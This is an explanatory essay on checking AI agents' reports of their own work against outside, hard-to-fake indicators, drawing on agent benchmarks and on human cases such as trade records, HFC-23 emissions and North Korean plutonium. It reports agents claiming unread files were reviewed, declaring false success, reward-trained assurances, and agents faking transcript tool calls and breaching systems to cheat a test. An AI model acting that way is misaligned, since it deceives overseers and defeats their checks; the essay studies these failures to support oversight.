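# Checking what AI agents say they achieved against physical indicators that are hard to fake

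## What AI agents report, how often it is false, and what an outside indicator adds

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps through tools or machines. It may edit a company's software, book flights, issue refunds or steer a robot arm. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, leaves it to work for minutes or hours, and then reads its written account of what it did. If the agent claims in that account to have achieved a result, such as fixing the files or paying the refund, the account is an *outcome report*. The *overseer* is the person or institution that must decide whether to believe the report, such as a programmer about to accept a change, a firm that uses an agent to run its customer service, or a public inspector.

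Checking an AI agent's report of its own work poses a problem that overseers of people and institutions have long faced. Governments publish their own growth figures, and factories report their own emissions. Both know more than their readers and gain from good news. One solution is to compare the report with something the reporter does not control. This idea is new for AI agents, and most of the evidence on how to apply it comes from human institutions. But evidence that agents' reports need checking accumulated during 2026.

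Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, told Fortune about a user who gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 80 files to go through and fix where possible (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). The agent reported all 80 done and supplied a full write-up, but it had opened only 11 of them.

### Three questions about one report

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's customer-service agent that tells a passenger it has updated a reservation and sent a $686 refund to the passenger's card. The airline's database has no record of this. An overseer could ask three different questions about the case.

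The evidence for whether an agent did the work it describes is its transcript, the log of every command it issued and every response it received. An *overclaim* is a report of work that the transcript shows the agent did not do.

The overseer checks whether the final state is as claimed by looking at the database after the agent has stopped. A *false success* is a report of success when the state of the world shows failure.

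The database could hold a perfect refund entry even if the world had not changed as intended. If the bank rejected the transfer, the passenger would still be $686 short.

An agent may skip half the work and still reach the right state by luck, or carry out every step it lists without helping the customer. Researchers have mostly compared agents' reports with transcripts and the state of computer systems, because both are easy to read. For robots, however, *CodeActionBench* (2026) checks claims of success against an independent verifier.

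### How often the reports are false

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review jobs much like the one in Russell's story. Agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. All the files fitted into each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so context limits could not explain why an agent left a file unread. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line programs, as they would for a customer.

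The scoring was generous, since it counted a file as touched once a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

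The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so the results also show how many defects a reader who trusts a false claim could miss. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned their readers.

More thorough work did not lead to more candid reports. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six of the models to delegate parts of the job to subagents, which are helper agents started by the main agent. The models read more files when they had to delegate, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, still did not disclose the gap. Within a model family, the more capable models did not disclose gaps more often either.

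These rates do not describe agents in general. The team made the jobs long and complicated partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and tuned them mainly against Claude Opus.

The figure is lower for ordinary programming work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 work reports from sessions that developers had agreed to publish, and compared the claims in each with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went further than the record allowed. In a separate analysis of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69.3% were overstatements of success.

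Much of the evidence in these cases was real. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's request was tracking, so the changes had not been delivered. Another reported a fix "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but the check was of the previous version of the software. An overseer who asked only whether the tests had passed or the service was healthy would have accepted both reports.

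In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real sessions in which a developer pushed back. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of trouble fell. The rise is statistically significant in the pooled data but not within editor-based or command-line sessions taken separately. Command-line sessions, where misreporting is more common, are concentrated in the later months, so the change in session type may explain part of the rise. Counting objections also leaves out every false report that nobody caught.

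False reports that users don't catch may matter more than those they do. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,623 failures that users had described on Reddit. In 10.3% of them, the agent reported an action it never took. When 73 experienced users rated the kinds of failure, the kinds they judged most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

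Advani compared agents' reports with final states on two public benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, and a program inspects the database at the end. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's closing message, and a manual check of 200 confirmed the sorting in 91.5% of cases. Agents falsely reported success in 45% of the airline failures and 48% of the retail failures. Rates by model ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the request should have worked, without any check of whether it had.

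Those percentages are shares of failed runs, but an overseer does not yet know which runs failed and so needs the share of success claims that are false. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, that share was about 12% (601 of 5,139) for the airline and retail tasks combined.

In the telecom tasks, false success dropped to 3% of failures (15 cases). There the simulated customer could also check the state of the system and see whether a repair had worked. Advani does not conclude that this caused the drop, because telecom was the only domain of its kind, it differed from the others in other ways, and 15 cases are too few to isolate the cause.

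The other benchmark, AppWorld, consists of errands across simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and other tasks. The agent records success or failure in a database field, so nobody has to interpret its closing message. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 75.8% were recorded as "success". These runs used older models, GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and came only from the two agent designs that ever entered "failure". Newer browser agents do not seem much better when a task goes wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, a 2026 study of web tasks with deliberately altered conditions, found that four of six text-based agents ended 99 to 100% of the altered runs by declaring completion, and that 54 to 85% of those runs had failed.

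### Why a second AI reading the transcript is a weak check

Agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, so developers often have another AI judge them. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench. Each judge in effect gave every run a suspicion score, and Advani measured the judges' skill by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

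Across five ways of asking, the best score any judge reached was 0.64, after Advani had deleted the agent's closing message from the transcript. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, made no real difference. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of commands and had to tell false successes from honest failures, the best score was 0.54.

The judges consistently erred by relying on what the agent itself had produced. They treated confident closing language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for runs that ended with such language than for runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the true outcome. On AppWorld, where there was no closing message, they took a long, busy list of actions as a good sign.

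A simple statistical classifier, trained on word patterns, scored 0.83 on tau2-bench. When it could flag a tenth of the runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best AI judge caught 13%. But half its alarms were false, and it too depends on the agent's wording. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both detectors and judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20 to 25% of cases.

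All five of those judges date from 2024 or 2025, and better results exist. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports accuracies of about 86 to 92% on phone tasks from benchmarks that were not used to select the judge. Its list of typical errors includes changes that do not appear on the screen, such as an item deleted from a database. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, both the work report and the record of the work, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of them. With a guide to the usual types of error, it found 87.0%, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the method only compares the report with the record and does not check whether the record matches the world.

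In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) used two judges to study a related problem, finding out whether an agent had done harm. One judge read the transcript, part of which the agent had written. The other never saw the transcript but could inspect the files, accounts and settings the agent had left behind. In two of the three test environments, the transcript judge found 53% of the confirmed harms. Counting harms reported by either judge raised this to 94%. In one task, the agent had replaced a user's stored payment card with a decoy, but in the transcript this looked like an ordinary save.

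The results were weaker in the third environment. The combination found 77% of harms, compared with 67% for the transcript alone, and the judge that inspected the state raised more false alarms on harmless runs (14 out of 86, compared with 6). Some harms leave no trace in the final state. Surprisingly, a single judge that had access to both sources did no better than the two separate judges, and it gathered less evidence than the judge that had access only to the state.

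An AI judge with access to the facts may still rule against them. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four AI judges the tools to run code, query databases and open files, then added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the judge and the dataset, this overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge had previously got right. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived where they should, but still marked the run as a failure. In 67 to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. An overseer would do well to decide how each reading will count before anyone interprets it.

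### How training can reward a false report

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer cannot distinguish finished work from a claim that the work is finished, training will reinforce both.

*EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task about delivering audio clips, which a coding agent had built along with the program that scored it. In two runs, the model under training tried to send the clips to a download tray without permission, and the system rejected the attempt. The model apologised in one run but told the user in the other that it had delivered the clips. Both runs later obtained permission, completed a proper delivery and received full reward, because the scoring program checked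 only the final state, not the transcript. The scoring therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged the false statement. Checking only final states misses false statements made along the way if the work is eventually completed correctly.

In other cases, training seems to have rewarded the appearance of success. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench were misleading. Yang and colleagues mention Qwen-AgentWorld, a system trained to predict what a tool would return, which learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. AI judges gave these predictions higher scores, although they were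 no more accurate. It is reasonable to guess that similar rewards explain the overclaiming in commercial agents, but Smyth and colleagues did not test this.

The general pattern is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If nothing depends on the measure, it changes mostly because the outcome changes, but a reward gives the reporter a reason to look for the easiest way to change it, which may leave the outcome unaffected. One Reddit user in the collection of Mittal and colleagues had measured a customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets. The agent learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that anything was fixed.

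Electricity meter readings and satellite images can become targets, just as written reports can. How well they resist manipulation depends on how hard it is to change them without producing the outcome.

### What an outside indicator adds

Economists compare a figure that the reporter controls with one that it does not. A government can publish any growth rate it likes, but it cannot so easily change how bright its cities look from space at night or how much trade its partners record at their own borders. If the true outcome is *y*, the reported one is *y + b*, where *b* is the exaggeration. The outside source gives a separate estimate, *y + e*, where *e* is its error. The gap between the two is *b − e*, the exaggeration minus the outside source's error. A single gap proves little, since *e* may be large. If the gaps grow where reporters have more to gain, exaggeration becomes the likelier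 explanation, provided that *e* does not also grow there.

An *indicator* is a measurable quantity that changes with the claimed outcome and does not come from the report. A *physical indicator* comes from matter or energy, such as light, electricity, weight or the concentration of a gas. For example, if an agent ran a furnace all night, the furnace drew current, and the power company's meter will have recorded it. *Calibration* means estimating how an indicator relates to the outcome, using cases where someone reliably knows the outcome.

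A database record is not a physical indicator, and anyone with write access can set it to any value with one command. The "success" entries in AppWorld's database were the agent's own report in another format. But when the work is purely digital, there may be no physical trace worth measuring. The nearest equivalent is then an *end-state check*, which compares the claim with records the agent cannot edit. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes building this into the software that runs agents, so that a check the working agent cannot write to decides whether a task is complete. Someone still has to measure how often that check accepts failed work.

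A record can serve as a physical indicator if it comes from the event itself or from another party's dealings with it, and if the agent can change it only by doing what it claims to have done. The record must also concern the same object and version as the claim, a condition the health check didn't meet because it ran on the older software. For the $686 refund, the entry at the passenger's bank would qualify. An entry in the airline's own system would not qualify if the agent can type it in, because it would show only that somebody had ordered a refund.

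Indicators outside the agent's report can still be *spoofed*, which means someone produces the signal an instrument looks for without producing the outcome. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, the experimenters forged a network response confirming that a shop had accepted a returned item. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the confirmation and declared the job finished without checking the order's status. The forgery deceived the agent in this test, but it would also have deceived an overseer who relied on the same confirmation.

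*Tampering* means altering the instrument, its surroundings or its record so that the reading is wrong. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to falsify them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. An overseer therefore cannot assume that an agent is unable to alter its transcript.

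One defence is *triangulation*, which means testing a single claim against several indicators whose errors are as independent as possible. Errors are *independent* when they do not share a cause, so one indicator being wrong does not make another more likely to be wrong. Independence is harder to achieve than it looks, even when indicators use different evidence. Setia and colleagues used two judges, one that examined the transcript and one that examined the final state. Across all three environments, both judges gave a verdict on 127 real harms, of which the transcript judge missed 51 and the state judge missed 28. If their errors had been independent, we would expect both to miss the same harm about 11 times, but they did so 18 times.

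## Listing what a true claim must leave behind in the world

Suppose an AI agent runs a small plastics workshop. It orders material, schedules the moulding machines and books deliveries. At the end of the week, it reports having made 10,000 parts. The overseer lives in another city and has never seen the machines. To check the report, the overseer should start by asking what else must be true if it is true.

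The workshop is imaginary and its numbers are round. Each part takes 0.2 kWh of electricity, on top of the 500 kWh a week that the building uses even when the machines are idle. Each part contains 50 g of plastic, and parts leave in cartons of 50. If the agent made 10,000 parts, the week's electricity use should be

500 + (10,000 × 0.2) = 2,500 kWh.

The parts contain 10,000 × 50 g = 500 kg of plastic, and the workshop must have used somewhat more, because moulding produces scrap. The parts fill 200 cartons with 2.5 kg of plastic in each, so the shipments should weigh 500 kg plus packaging. Customers should in due course pay for 10,000 parts at the agreed price. A smaller output would change every line:

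| What to look for | If the agent made 10,000 parts | If it made 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2,500 kWh | 1,700 kWh |
| Plastic, before scrap | 500 kg | 300 kg |
| Cartons shipped | 200 | 120 |
| Weight shipped, without packaging | 500 kg | 300 kg |
| Customer payments | for 10,000 parts | for 6,000 parts |

The calculation also works backwards, from a meter reading to a number of parts. A reading of 2,100 kWh points to (2,100 − 500) ÷ 0.2 = 8,000 parts. The result depends on the assumptions, so if the idle building really uses 600 kWh, the same reading points to 7,500 parts.

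### Four sources of consequences

Anyone who knows how a factory works could draw up that list. For less familiar work it helps to search in four places.

*Inputs used up* are what the work consumes, such as electricity, raw material, fuel or machine time. They are better evidence of effort than of success, since a machine that makes 10,000 defective parts uses as much electricity as one that makes 10,000 good ones.

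*By-products released* include scrap, heat, exhaust gas and wear on the moulds. Nobody wants them, so whoever reports the work may not think of them. In the workshop, the scrap bin should hold the plastic that left the store minus the plastic in the parts. Nuclear inspectors apply the same idea, which they call material balance accounting.

*Matching records held by a counterparty* exist wherever the work involves someone else. The courier weighs the cartons, and the customer's bank records the payment. Economists check China's growth figures against its trading partners' records in the same way.

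*Later effects* follow if the outcome is real. Customers fit the parts into their own products, then reorder or complain. These effects arrive late but are often closest to what the overseer cares about.

A missing consequence counts against the claim if the instrument works and the consequence was really necessary. A consequence that is present supports the claim only to the extent that it would have been absent if the claim were false. The workshop's lights, for example, would be on whether it made 10,000 parts or none. Calling a consequence necessary also usually relies on an unstated assumption, such as that the workshop had no finished parts in stock. If it began the week with 4,000, it could make 6,000 more and still ship 200 full cartons. The shipping weight would then match the report, but the electricity use would be too low.

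### Exports that did not arrive as imports

When goods cross a border, two customs authorities record them. An importer who understates a shipment to save tax falsifies only one of the records. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used this to study trade from Hong Kong to China in 1998. For each of 1,663 products, they took the value Hong Kong recorded as exports to China and the value China recorded as imports from Hong Kong, and calculated

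gap = log(recorded exports) − log(recorded imports).

If importers were honest and records were perfect, every gap would be zero. Fisman and Wei estimated how the gap varied with the Chinese tax on each product, which averaged 36% and ranged from 13% to 104%. The slope was 2.93, with a standard error of 0.74, so each extra percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3% larger.

The average gap was misleading because it showed no sign of evasion. It was slightly negative, meaning that for the typical product China recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports. Most of Hong Kong's shipments to China were goods from elsewhere passing through, and Chinese customs apparently counted some of them as Hong Kong's own. China taxed a product at the same rate either way, so importers had no tax reason to misstate its origin. This counting error was large, but there was no reason for it to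 grow with the tax rate, as the gap did.

A slope alone could reflect some other difference between high-tax and low-tax products, so Fisman and Wei worked out what else evasion would cause. If importers were passing off goods as similar products with lower taxes, the gap should be larger where taxes on the similar products were low, and it was. When they measured the gap in quantities instead of values, it did not clearly rise with a product's own tax until they also accounted for the tax on similar products. This suggests that China's records included much of the missing merchandise under another name.

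A change in furniture taxes provided a small natural experiment. In 1996, tax rates within narrow furniture categories differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% higher for the items with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. China made the rates uniform in 1997, and that 64% difference shrank to about 3%. The estimated effect of tax also nearly disappeared for products wholly exempt from tariffs, where importers had little to gain by lying.

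Importers probably left the Hong Kong record alone because another authority held it and nobody was using it against them. Economists had generally attributed such discrepancies to measurement error. To remove the discrepancy, an importer would have needed the exporter to file a matching false declaration. Some may have arranged this, in which case the study underestimates evasion.

The comparison could not identify which importers cheated. Tax rates explained only 2% of the variation in the gap from product to product, so the gap for any one product is almost no guide to whether its importers lied. Goods that smugglers hid from both authorities would not appear. A firm with thousands of reports from AI agents could use the method to test whether discrepancies grow where an agent's reward depends more on what it reports, but the method would be little help in checking a single week at the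 workshop.

### A gas that factories were supposed to destroy

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23 as a by-product. They release about 3 kg of it for every 100 kg of refrigerant unless they capture and burn it. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 12,690 tonnes of carbon dioxide. China and India made three quarters of the world's HCFC-22. China reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017, and India ordered its producers to incinerate the gas in October 2016.

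Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated how much HFC-23 the world should have emitted if these reports were true. They estimated emissions from refrigerant production and subtracted the amounts that countries reported destroying, which left 2,400 tonnes for 2017. They then compared this inventory with air measurements from five remote stations in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania.

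Because HFC-23 survives in the atmosphere for about 228 years, nearly everything that factories release accumulates. To a good approximation,

yearly emissions = yearly increase in the atmosphere + amount in the atmosphere ÷ 228.

In 2018 the concentration was 31.1 parts per trillion and rising by 1.1 a year. One part per trillion of this gas, spread through the whole atmosphere, weighs about 12,400 tonnes. Emissions that year must therefore have included about 13,600 tonnes to produce the increase and another 1,700 to replace gas that had decayed, for a total of 15,300 tonnes. Stanley and colleagues used a more detailed model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes and got 15,900 tonnes, give or take 900, the highest figure on record. For 2017, their estimate from air measurements exceeded the inventory by 12,500 tonnes. If the reported cuts had happened, the concentration would have stopped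 rising after about 2016.

It mattered that they had predicted an amount and not only a direction. Emissions did fall between 2014 and 2016, and a 2018 paper led by P. G. Simmonds had found the timing consistent with China's cuts. But the fall was only about 1,600 tonnes, with an uncertainty just as large, whereas China's reports implied a fall of about 13,000. Refrigerant production also fell by 6.3% in those years, which could explain the drop in emissions without any extra destruction.

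The inventory method has its own errors. Its estimates closely matched atmospheric measurements before 2006 and from 2009 to 2012, but the 2014 estimate was 6,300 tonnes too high, probably because some plants kept burning the gas after an international scheme stopped rewarding them for it. The 2017 estimate was too low by twice that amount.

A plant that vents gas can easily write a record saying it destroyed the gas, but it cannot recover what it released. The gas mixes into the atmosphere and reaches instruments in other countries, so the plant can keep their readings down only by not releasing it.

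Because of that mixing, the measurements also could not show who was responsible. Stanley and colleagues thought it likely that China had missed its target, but could not rule out large unreported production of HCFC-22. At 3 kg of HFC-23 per 100 kg of HCFC-22, unreported production would have to exceed 400,000 tonnes, over two fifths of the reported world total, to explain the whole discrepancy. It is therefore unlikely to be the sole explanation, though it could be part of it. India's reported cut of 1,900 tonnes in 2017 was too small for the comparison to test. The discrepancy also did not establish a treaty breach, because the duty to destroy the gas under the Montreal Protocol began only on 1 January 2020, according to the industry briefing *Trends in HFC-23 By-Product Emissions from HCFC-22 Production*.

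### Plutonium with the wrong history

In May 1992, North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it had separated about 100 g of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and using it in a weapon requires separating it chemically from the fuel. North Korea said it had done this in a single campaign in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon.

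Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle purified plutonium. Albright (1994) explains in *North Korean Plutonium Production* how the results conflicted with the declaration.

The wipes contained a clock. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After *t* years,

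americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(*t*/14) − 1.

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. One campaign would have left one date, but the samples indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The plutonium and the waste also contained different shares of plutonium-240. That share grows the longer fuel stays in a reactor, and chemical separation does not change it, so the two should have matched if they came from the same rods. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former inspector recalls that Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared them to two gloves that do not fit. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea had declared, which implied more plutonium in each tonne.

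North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the new, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove box measurements.

North Korea tried to hide the traces it knew about. Satellite photographs showed that it had covered one suspected waste site with earth and landscaped it, and had banked soil against the lower storey of a building that may have held waste tanks. According to an American official whom Albright cites, North Korea did this shortly before inspections began. Yet it let inspectors wipe the glove boxes. The former inspector in the PNNL conversations explains that the IAEA had only just gained access to the technique, through its work in Iraq, and that the North Koreans did not know what a wipe could reveal. The United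 States and other countries helped evaluate the samples, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Program* by the former CIA analyst Torrey Froscher (2019).

Two years later North Korea cooperated less. It maintained that nearly all the reactor's original fuel had stayed in place since 1986. If so, the rods should have shown eight years of irradiation, in a pattern that depended on their position in the core. The IAEA asked to select a few hundred rods from known positions as North Korea emptied the reactor. North Korea refused, unloaded almost all the fuel in under a month, and offered samples from the storage pond. By then nobody could tell which position each rod had come from, so the IAEA could no longer use the fuel to check the claim. An overseer should therefore list the traces before the work is finished, while there is still time to preserve them.

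The isotopes could not show how much plutonium was missing, because a gram has the same isotopic ratios as a kilogram. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) left open whether the undeclared amount was "grams or kilograms". If the extra plutonium came from a small research reactor, Albright estimates a few tens of grams at most. If North Korea removed 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel from the main reactor during a shutdown in 1989, that fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kg of plutonium. Testing waste from the suspected sites might have narrowed the range, but North Korea refused access and in March 1993 announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

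Fifteen years later, estimates for the 1990 campaign still ranged from about 90 g to 9 kg, as the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis describes in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*. By then North Korea had handed over thousands of pages of records, which Albright himself judged consistent with its account. The question may be getting harder to settle. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) warns that demolishing the site or building over it would make past activity harder to verify.

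### Claims that leave few traces

Much of the work AI agents report doesn't move matter the way manufacturing, trade and chemistry do. If an agent reviews a contract and advises a firm that it is safe to sign, good and bad advice use the same computing time and produce similar documents. If the advice is wrong, a dispute might expose the mistake years later, or the firm might ignore the advice and never find out.

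Claims to have averted a risk are harder still to check, because success means that nothing happens. The workshop's agent might report that it rearranged the schedule to prevent breakdowns, cutting the chance of one from 5% a week to 1%. A week without a breakdown has a probability of 99% if the claim is true and 95% if the change did nothing, so it favours the claim by a factor of only 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04. Even a year without a breakdown would favour it by a factor of about 8.5, assuming the weeks are independent and nothing else changed.

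Asking for a narrower claim sometimes helps. "I prevented a breakdown" leaves little to check, but if "I had the worn bearing on machine 3 replaced" is true, there should be an old bearing, a supplier's invoice and a machine that vibrates less. This evidence would confirm the repair, though not that the bearing was about to fail.

The overseer can also arrange for honest work to leave a trace. Reading files does not change them, but an overseer who has planted defects in them can check whether the agent finds any, as in OverclaimBench. Agents there missed many of the defects even when they had touched every file, so missing one is weak evidence of skipped work. If an agent claims a full review but finds none of ten defects, that is much stronger evidence.

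## Judging how hard an indicator is to fake

If the workshop's agent made only 6,000 of the 10,000 parts it reported, it could fake some of the expected consequences far more easily than others. The overseer should therefore ask how hard it would be to change each indicator without producing the outcome, and compare that with how hard it would be to produce the outcome.

Suppose plastic costs $2 a kilogram, electricity costs $0.15 per kWh and customers pay $0.50 a part. Making the missing 4,000 parts would take 200 kg of plastic ($400) and 800 kWh of electricity ($120), or $520 before labour and wear. The agent could fake the meter reading by leaving the heaters running over the weekend, for $120. It could fake the shipping weight by having someone fill the 80 missing cartons with 200 kg of sand, for perhaps $10. Both indicators are physical, but faking the meter reading would cost 23% as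 much as making the parts, and faking the weight would cost 2%. The payments are much harder to fake, because independent customers would have to hand over $2,000 for parts that never arrived.

Let *C* be the cost of achieving the outcome, *F* the cost of faking the indicator, *p* the chance that the overseer catches the fake and *L* what the reporter then loses. Faking is the cheaper option if

*F* + *pL* < *C*.

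If *F* is larger than *C*, faking is pointless even when nobody inspects. For the electricity meter, *F* is $400 less than *C*, so the expected penalty for faking has to make up the difference. An overseer who catches one fake in ten would need a penalty of $4,000.

These sums fit a human factory owner better than an AI agent, which doesn't pay the electricity bill. If the agent already controls the heaters, it can produce a fake that costs the factory owner $120 with one command. For agents, it makes more sense to measure *F* by the number of steps, permissions and people to persuade. An overseer can raise *F* by withholding a permission. Fines don't deter software, but developers can train a model against the fakes they discover.

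### Oil that was mostly water

In the early 1960s, the commodities broker Tino De Angelis borrowed heavily against vegetable oil that his company, Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, claimed to hold in storage tanks. The tanks held mostly water, but oil floats, so an inspector who sampled from the top of a tank would find oil. The fraud came to light in 1963, when a crash in the futures market bankrupted the company and its creditors went looking for their collateral. Losses exceeded $180 million, and the firms affected included American Express, Bank of America and Chase Manhattan.

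In a tank 10 m deep, half a metre of oil floating on water is enough to deceive someone who samples the surface, and it costs about 5% as much as a full tank of oil. Sampling from the bottom would force the owner to fill the tank with oil or rig the spot where the inspector samples. A pressure gauge at the base would also help tell oil from water, because vegetable oil is about 8% less dense. The lenders' physical evidence came from the surface, but they were lending against the volume of oil.

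### What determines the cost of a fake

Few overseers can price a fake in dollars, but they can usually find out the facts that determine the price.

Who owns the instrument matters most when an agent could fake the indicator just by changing a number. If the workshop's agent reads its own meter and types in the result, it can easily enter a false one. When the power company reads the meter, the agent has to waste real electricity or interfere with someone else's equipment. Anyone who can move, recalibrate or switch off the instrument is in effect an owner. For example, officials have altered the air monitors that their superiors used to judge them.

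An overseer can also count the outsiders who would have to cooperate in a fake. An importer who wanted to hide a false declaration from Fisman and Wei's comparison needed one exporter to file a matching one. If a fake requires three unconnected people and each has a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is less than 1%. If they share an employer or a stake in the result, that calculation fails and they may count as one person.

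An agent can make some traces in advance and reuse them. The workshop's agent could photograph one full pallet in January and send the picture every week. The overseer can prevent this by waiting for the report before choosing what to ask for, such as the weight of carton 137 or a particular part cut in half. The agent then needs to have all the cartons ready, since it doesn't know which one the overseer will pick.

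Finally, an indicator is harder to fake if the reporter doesn't know the overseer is watching it. North Korea let inspectors take wipe samples from its glove boxes because it did not know what the samples could reveal. This advantage doesn't last, because an overseer who acts on an indicator gives the reporter a chance to work out what it was.

### How much weight a fakeable indicator can bear

Economists have studied how strongly a reward should depend on a result that someone can falsify. In the simplest case, each unit of exaggeration costs the same amount, so faking is profitable whenever the reward per unit is higher than that cost. In the workshop, faking one part on the electricity meter takes 0.2 kWh, or 3 cents. If the operator earns a bonus of 2 cents for each part that the meter reading implies, wasting electricity loses money, but with a bonus of 5 cents it is profitable.

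Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, analysed a contract between two people, one of whom can falsify the publicly visible result at a cost. They looked for the best contract that leaves no reason to falsify. For a broad class of cost functions, the payment under this contract is fixed over a lower range of results. Above that range it rises with the result, but by less than one dollar for each extra dollar. They also found that the best contract overall sometimes tolerates falsification, though not at the highest results.

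If some faking is unavoidable, the overseer has to decide how far to trust the indicator anyway. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model a decision-maker who sees a figure *x* and wants to know the true quality *η* behind it. The decision-maker announces a weight *β*, meaning that each extra unit of *x* earns the reporter *β* units of reward. Reporters respond by inflating the figure:

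*x* = *η* + *mβγ*.

Here *m* is how easy the figure is to manipulate in general, and *γ* is how able or willing a particular reporter is to manipulate it. A higher weight leads to more inflation. If every reporter had the same *γ*, the inflation would do no harm, because the decision-maker could subtract the same amount from everyone. Differences in *γ* do the damage, because they make a skilled faker look like a good performer.

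Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which *m* is 1, true quality and faking ability each have a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. Once the decision-maker has corrected for average inflation, the mean squared error is

(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴.

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in quality. The second is the error from faking, which rises with the fourth power of *β* because a higher weight encourages faking and makes each fake count for more.

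| How the decision-maker sets the weight | Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the indicator | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses data from before anyone had a reason to fake | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates on the faked data until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
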